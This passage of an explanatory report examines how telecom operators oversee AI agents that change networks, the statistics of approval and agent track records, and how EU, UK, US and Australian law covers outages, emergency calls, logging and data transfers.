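For slower decisions, whether to wait for an engineer's approval depends on how many calls a mistake could block. Suppose an overloaded site drops 50 calls a minute and an engineer takes 15 minutes to approve a remedy, so waiting loses 750 calls. If a wrong remedy would block 10,000 calls, acting at once loses fewer calls on average as long as the chance of a mistake that the engineer would have stopped is below 7.5%. For a change that could block 92 million calls, as AT&T's did, that chance would have to be below about one in 120,000.

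Deutsche Telekom lets agents make most decisions, but Tomás reported in October 2026 that it was keeping human approval for critical changes. Its staff can stop an agent at any point. The company also sells agent software, and its *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026) advises business customers to build in access rights, traceability and human approval from the start.

Some operators let agents only give advice, as BT does at first with each new use. Others limit agents to narrow cases, such as weather-related faults at NBN Co. Telefónica Deutschland has tested agents that design network slices, but only as a proof of concept, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*. When NGMN published its report, Luke Ibbetson, Vodafone's head of research and development, listed "appropriate human oversight" among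 the conditions for wider use.

Operators may relax these rules as agents build a good record, but for critical changes that record would have to be very long. If an agent completes 1,000 actions without a serious mistake, an operator can be 95% confident only that its rate of such mistakes is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 120,000, the agent would need to complete about 360,000 actions without a serious mistake. Replacing the model or letting it keep learning weakens this evidence, because the changed agent may fail tests it passed before.

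## What regulators require

Language models used on telecom networks can be subject to both AI law and network law. The requirements of AI law depend on what a system is for. Network law covers outages, emergency calls and customer data, and it applies whether an engineer, a script or a model made the mistake. The EU has both kinds of law, while the UK, the US and Australia regulate operators mainly through network law.

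### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An operator's system therefore falls under point 2 only if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure.

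Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), public telecom networks can count as critical infrastructure only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. If two operators ran the same agent and only one was designated, only that one would have a high-risk system. A designated operator need not reveal its status to suppliers, because it can require AI Act compliance when it buys software.

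The meaning of "safety component" is more contentious. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. *Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide from the Austrian telecom regulator RTR, quotes the recital's examples of water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

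The EU changed its definition of a safety component in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation is not a safety component. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if it is used only for these purposes.

The Commission's May draft predates these amendments and interprets the term narrowly. The test is whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents physical harm. Recital 55 also mentions systems that directly protect people, which matters in telecoms because someone can die when an emergency call fails, even if the network equipment is undamaged.

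### Three systems tested against the definition

A chatbot that answers questions about specifications is almost certainly not high-risk. The Commission's draft lists using AI to consult a technical guide for network maintenance among the uses without a direct safety function. A wrong answer, like the Release 17 rule given to the phone engineer, could still reach a product or a network, but only if an engineer acted on it.

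**A diagnosis assistant** is probably not high-risk either. The draft also gives trouble ticket management as an example that isn't high-risk. The European Commission's website describes a similar system for electricity, which warns a grid control centre of a likely outage. The Commission doesn't consider it high-risk because it is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself.

An operator can't rely on human review to reach this result, because the draft states that human involvement doesn't change a system's class, which depends on its purpose. If an operator depended on an assistant alone to detect that emergency calls were failing, the assistant might become a safety component. Its provider could then claim an exemption for preparatory tasks, but the draft denies it to systems that make a specific recommendation, which includes naming a root cause and a remedy.

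**An agent that changes routing** is the hard case. Several points suggest that it falls outside the category:

- The draft lists network optimisation among the uses without a direct safety function.
- If the network depends on the agent to route traffic, the agent doesn't fit recital 55, which describes components that the infrastructure can function without.
- The Commission's website excludes a system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid, even though its errors could affect supply, because the link to any harm is indirect.

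The amended Act suggests that an assistant that controls routing could be high-risk, since a routing mistake can block emergency calls and so endanger people. The draft also treats a traffic-light control system as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. It asks assessors to consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. Phones can often make emergency calls over another operator's network, which could count as a backup, but in the AT&T outage, phones that had attached to an AT&T tower couldn't reach 911.

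The agent's purpose will probably decide many cases. An agent that balances traffic to save capacity looks like optimisation, while one that reroutes emergency calls when a core site fails is much more likely to count as a safety component, because it exists to protect people. It is unclear how a general-purpose routing agent that does both would be classified, so an operator would be prudent to prepare for the high-risk duties. Splitting the agent into smaller ones wouldn't avoid those duties, because under the draft, linked agents with a shared purpose are assessed as a single system.

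AI built into radio equipment can also become high-risk through EU product safety law, though the July amendments narrowed that route too. A product doesn't qualify as high-risk merely because it needs an outside assessment for interference or spectrum use.

### Duties, and when they start

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator that buys a finished agent is the deployer, while one that builds an agent on someone else's model, as Deutsche Telekom did with Gemini, would usually be both provider and deployer.

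| Duty for a high-risk system | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect evidence on performance after release | Follow the instructions for use and watch how the system operates |
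| Incidents | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Tell the provider and the authorities |
| Workplace | – | Tell affected workers and their representatives |

The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the deployer's duties, none of which requires a person to approve every change. The people in charge must be able to intervene, which for a routing agent means having enough time and information to stop it before a bad change spreads. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It expects a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

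The logging duty has a gap for operators that use closed models. It covers only logs under the operator's control, but the developer may hold the record of which model version answered and how. Operators can close the gap by storing each prompt and reply themselves, or by requiring access to the developer's records in the contract.

A provider also needs a written agreement with the suppliers of any models and tools inside a high-risk system, setting out the information and technical access the provider will receive. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. An operator that downloaded an open model could find it hard to get such an agreement, because it may have had no dealings with the developer beyond accepting a licence.

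Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Guides that still give August 2026 for these duties are out of date.

Systems already in use by 2 December 2027, and further copies of the same type and model, are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a guide from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, advises operators of critical infrastructure to use the delay to prepare. The regulation doesn't settle whether replacing the language model inside an agent is a significant change, so an operator that did this in 2028 would have to work that out. Operators replace models often, so few agents are likely to remain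 exempt for long.

The AI literacy duty already applies to every operator, whatever the risk class. The July amendments softened it, so employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

### Security and incident reports under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, matters more to operators today than the AI Act's high-risk rules. It applies to telecom operators through each member state's legislation and requires them to manage risks to their networks with measures that include access control, continuity and supply chain security. Under Article 21, operators must consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier, which would include the developer of a closed model. Managers must approve and oversee these measures and take training, and they can be held liable for failures.

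NIS2 defines an incident by its effect. An event that compromises the availability of a service counts, so a configuration mistake qualifies as well as an attack. If the incident is significant, for example because it severely disrupts service, the operator must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within a month of that notification, including the likely root cause

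The final report could reveal that a model wrote the faulty configuration, but only if the operator had recorded the model's involvement.

The definition of "significant" varies between countries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines the term for cloud, data-centre and managed-service providers, among others, but not for telecom operators as such. A cloud company that hosts an operator's model would follow these rules for its own failures, while the operator would follow national ones. For the largest entities, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

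A separate EU law, the European Electronic Communications Code, requires countries to ensure that voice providers take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable without interruption. It contains no exception for automated decisions.

### The United Kingdom

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires operators to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises" and to prepare for them. The term covers anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, so it includes an outage that an agent causes by mistake. The regulator Ofcom can demand information, inspect operators and fine them up to 10% of turnover.

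The UK's Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 contain the closest thing to a human approval rule in any of the four jurisdictions. One authorised person must propose any significant or manual change to a security critical function, and another responsible person must approve it before anyone makes it. A function is security critical if its operation is likely to have a material effect on a whole network or a substantial part of it. In the UK, this rule would have prohibited the change that AT&T's employee loaded without a colleague's review.

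Government lawyers wrote the rule with people in mind. If an agent drafts a change to core routing, an engineer would presumably have to adopt the proposal and a second engineer approve it, though no regulator has confirmed this reading. Under the same regulations, operators must make changes through automated functions where possible, so an agent could adjust one antenna unaided because the change would be neither manual nor significant.

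The regulations also require operators to keep records of access to security critical functions for at least 13 months, more than twice the AI Act's minimum for logs. A government code of practice published in December 2022 explains how larger operators can comply. The code isn't binding in itself, but Ofcom takes it into account, and operators that depart from it must be able to explain why.

In June 2023, a configuration error in a file on a BT server disrupted the service that connects emergency calls across the UK, and nearly 14,000 calls failed over about ten and a half hours. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in July 2024 for being poorly prepared, with inadequate warning systems and procedures. An operator would have faced the same questions about its preparation if a language model had written the faulty file.

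### The United States

The FCC requires operators to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes). After discovering the outage, the operator has two hours to notify the FCC, three days to file an initial report and 30 days to file a final one.

A fault affecting 30,000 users reaches the threshold in half an hour. At a site with 1,500 users, BT's average, it would take

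900,000 ÷ 1,500 = 600 minutes, or ten hours.

An agent could therefore make many small mistakes, each lasting a few hours, without the FCC hearing of them, so only operators' own records can show how often agents make mistakes at individual sites.

Emergency calls have separate rules. Mobile operators must deliver all 911 calls to a call centre, and they must warn affected call centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that could block calls. In August 2023 a contractor's technician accidentally disabled part of AT&T's network during testing, which blocked 911 calls in parts of four states. AT&T, not the contractor, agreed to pay $950,000 in a settlement with the FCC in August 2024.

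After AT&T's much larger outage of February 2024, the FCC's public safety staff referred the case to the agency's enforcement staff to consider possible violations. The public safety staff's November 2024 notice on industry practices created no new duties.

Section 222 of the Communications Act protects information about customers' calls, services and locations. An operator remains responsible for this data after passing it to a supplier. In September 2024 AT&T agreed to pay $13 million after attackers took customer data from a supplier's cloud system. The supplier should have deleted or returned the data years earlier. An operator that sends tickets to an AI company faces the same problem, so it needs to know how long the company keeps prompts and how to verify that it deletes them.

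### Australia after the Optus failures

Australia's emergency call rules changed after two outages at Optus, the country's second-largest operator. In November 2023, a change in routing information from an outside network exceeded preset limits on about 90 Optus routers, which disconnected themselves. More than 2,000 people couldn't reach Triple Zero, the emergency number. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, also found that Optus hadn't checked on the welfare of 369 people whose calls had failed. Optus paid penalties of more than A$12 million.

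In September 2025 a firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls across several states and territories for about 13 hours. An independent review by Kerry Schott found that 455 calls failed, and the outage has been linked to deaths. Ordinary calls kept working, so general network measurements looked normal. An agent that judged its changes by total call volume would also have missed the failure.

The government and ACMA responded in stages:

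| Measure | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Outage communication standard, from the end of 2024 | Operators must tell the public about major outages and keep them updated |
| Revised emergency call rules, in force by November 2025 | Base stations that lose their connection to the core must stop transmitting, so that phones switch to another network; operators must test emergency calling and share outage information with emergency services |
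| Triple Zero Custodian legislation, late 2025 | A government office can demand information from operators about emergency calling, and ACMA can direct them to act |

The base station rule addresses the same failure that trapped some AT&T customers in 2024. It would also limit the harm from an agent's mistake in the core, because it takes effect after a failure. It wouldn't have helped in September 2025, when the base stations stayed connected and only emergency calls failed.

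Optus's supplier Nokia took part in the firewall upgrade, and Schott found mistakes by both companies. Optus still had to answer to the regulator and Parliament for the failed emergency calls.

### Guidance without legal force

The ITU's *Potential requirements and methodology for deploying and assessing generative AI models* (2025) is the most detailed official document on language models in telecom networks. It is a technical report, not a regulation, and states that mandatory provisions are outside its scope. It grades each potential requirement as "of critical value", "expected" or "of added value" instead of using the "shall" and "should" of a standard.

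The ITU report proposes assessing a model's knowledge of telecoms, the risks of integrating it into operations, and its performance on a given task. It lists knowledge of telecom standards among the critical requirements. Its risk chapter covers performance, privacy, bias, transparency and accountability, compliance, and security. An operator could use this structure for its own tests, but the report's recommendations are not legally binding.

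Industry bodies have been more direct about agents. *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reported in September that TM Forum had urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions, though it can't enforce this advice. In November the GSMA and the ITU signed a letter of intent on open telecom AI, but *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026) describes it as non-binding, with no funding or timeline.

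From June to early December 2026, the FCC, Ofcom and ACMA do not appear to have published rules or guidance specifically about AI agents that change telecom networks. The EU's July regulation mentions agentic AI only as a category for the bodies that certify AI systems. Operators have to decide for themselves how older rules apply to agents, without knowing how a regulator would interpret those rules.

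### Four questions compared

| | EU | UK | US | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve a change? | No general rule; high-risk systems need people who can intervene | Yes, for significant changes to security critical functions | No general federal rule | No specific rule |
| Must the operator report a failure? | Yes, with an early warning within 24 hours if it is significant | Yes, as soon as reasonably practicable if the effect is significant | Yes, within two hours above the threshold | Yes, for major outages and those affecting emergency calls |
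| Who answers for a vendor's model? | The operator under network law; the vendor may share AI Act duties | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| May network data leave the country? | Yes, with conditions on personal data | Yes, except that some monitoring tools must stay out of four countries | Usually, with limits on bulk sensitive data | Yes, but the operator stays accountable |

Only the UK legally requires approval before certain changes. Elsewhere, approval is mostly a matter of company policy. Tomás reports, for example, that Deutsche Telekom still requires human approval for critical changes. Such policies are easier to relax than laws when approval starts to slow the work.

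US operators have much less time than EU operators to make their first reports of an outage. If an agent's change took down a national network at 2:45 am and staff noticed at once, a US operator would have to warn affected 911 call centres by 3:15 am and the FCC by 4:45 am. An EU operator would have until 2:45 am the next day to send an early warning. These deadlines give investigators little time to establish whether a model was involved, so it would be more useful to ask about this in the later reports.

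Regulators hold the operator responsible because it runs the network, so whether it can pass the cost on to a vendor depends on their contract. Vendors commonly cap their liability at a multiple of the fees paid, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability altogether. An operator that ran 10,000 investigations a day at $0.20 each would pay about $730,000 a year. If its contract capped liability at one year's fees, the operator could recover only a small fraction of a fine like BT's.

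From 9 December 2026, a revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured because defective software blocked an emergency call could then sue the software's maker, though proving the cause would be hard. The directive doesn't cover an operator's own lost revenue or fines. In the UK, people who suffer loss because an operator broke its security duties can sue the operator, but they need Ofcom's consent.

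The UK has the strictest rules on where data may go. Operators must not keep real-time network monitoring or analysis tools in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or allow access to them from those countries. An assistant that reads live alarms would probably count as such a tool. The rule covers where the equipment and its users are, so it doesn't by itself prohibit running a Chinese open model in London. Operators must also be able to run their networks without relying on people, equipment or data abroad if necessary, which is a reason to keep a fallback for any model hosted overseas.

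The US has no general requirement to keep network data in the country, but Justice Department rules in force since April 2025 restrict giving China, Russia and four other countries access to bulk sensitive data. For precise location data, "bulk" means more than 1,000 devices, fewer than a single large base station may serve. The rules exempt transactions that are an ordinary part of providing telecom services, but it is unclear whether this covers sending location records to an AI vendor. Australian privacy law generally allows operators to send personal data abroad, but they can be liable for what the recipient does with it. Australian operators must also notify the government of planned changes that could seriously harm their network's security, which could include moving network management to an overseas AI service.
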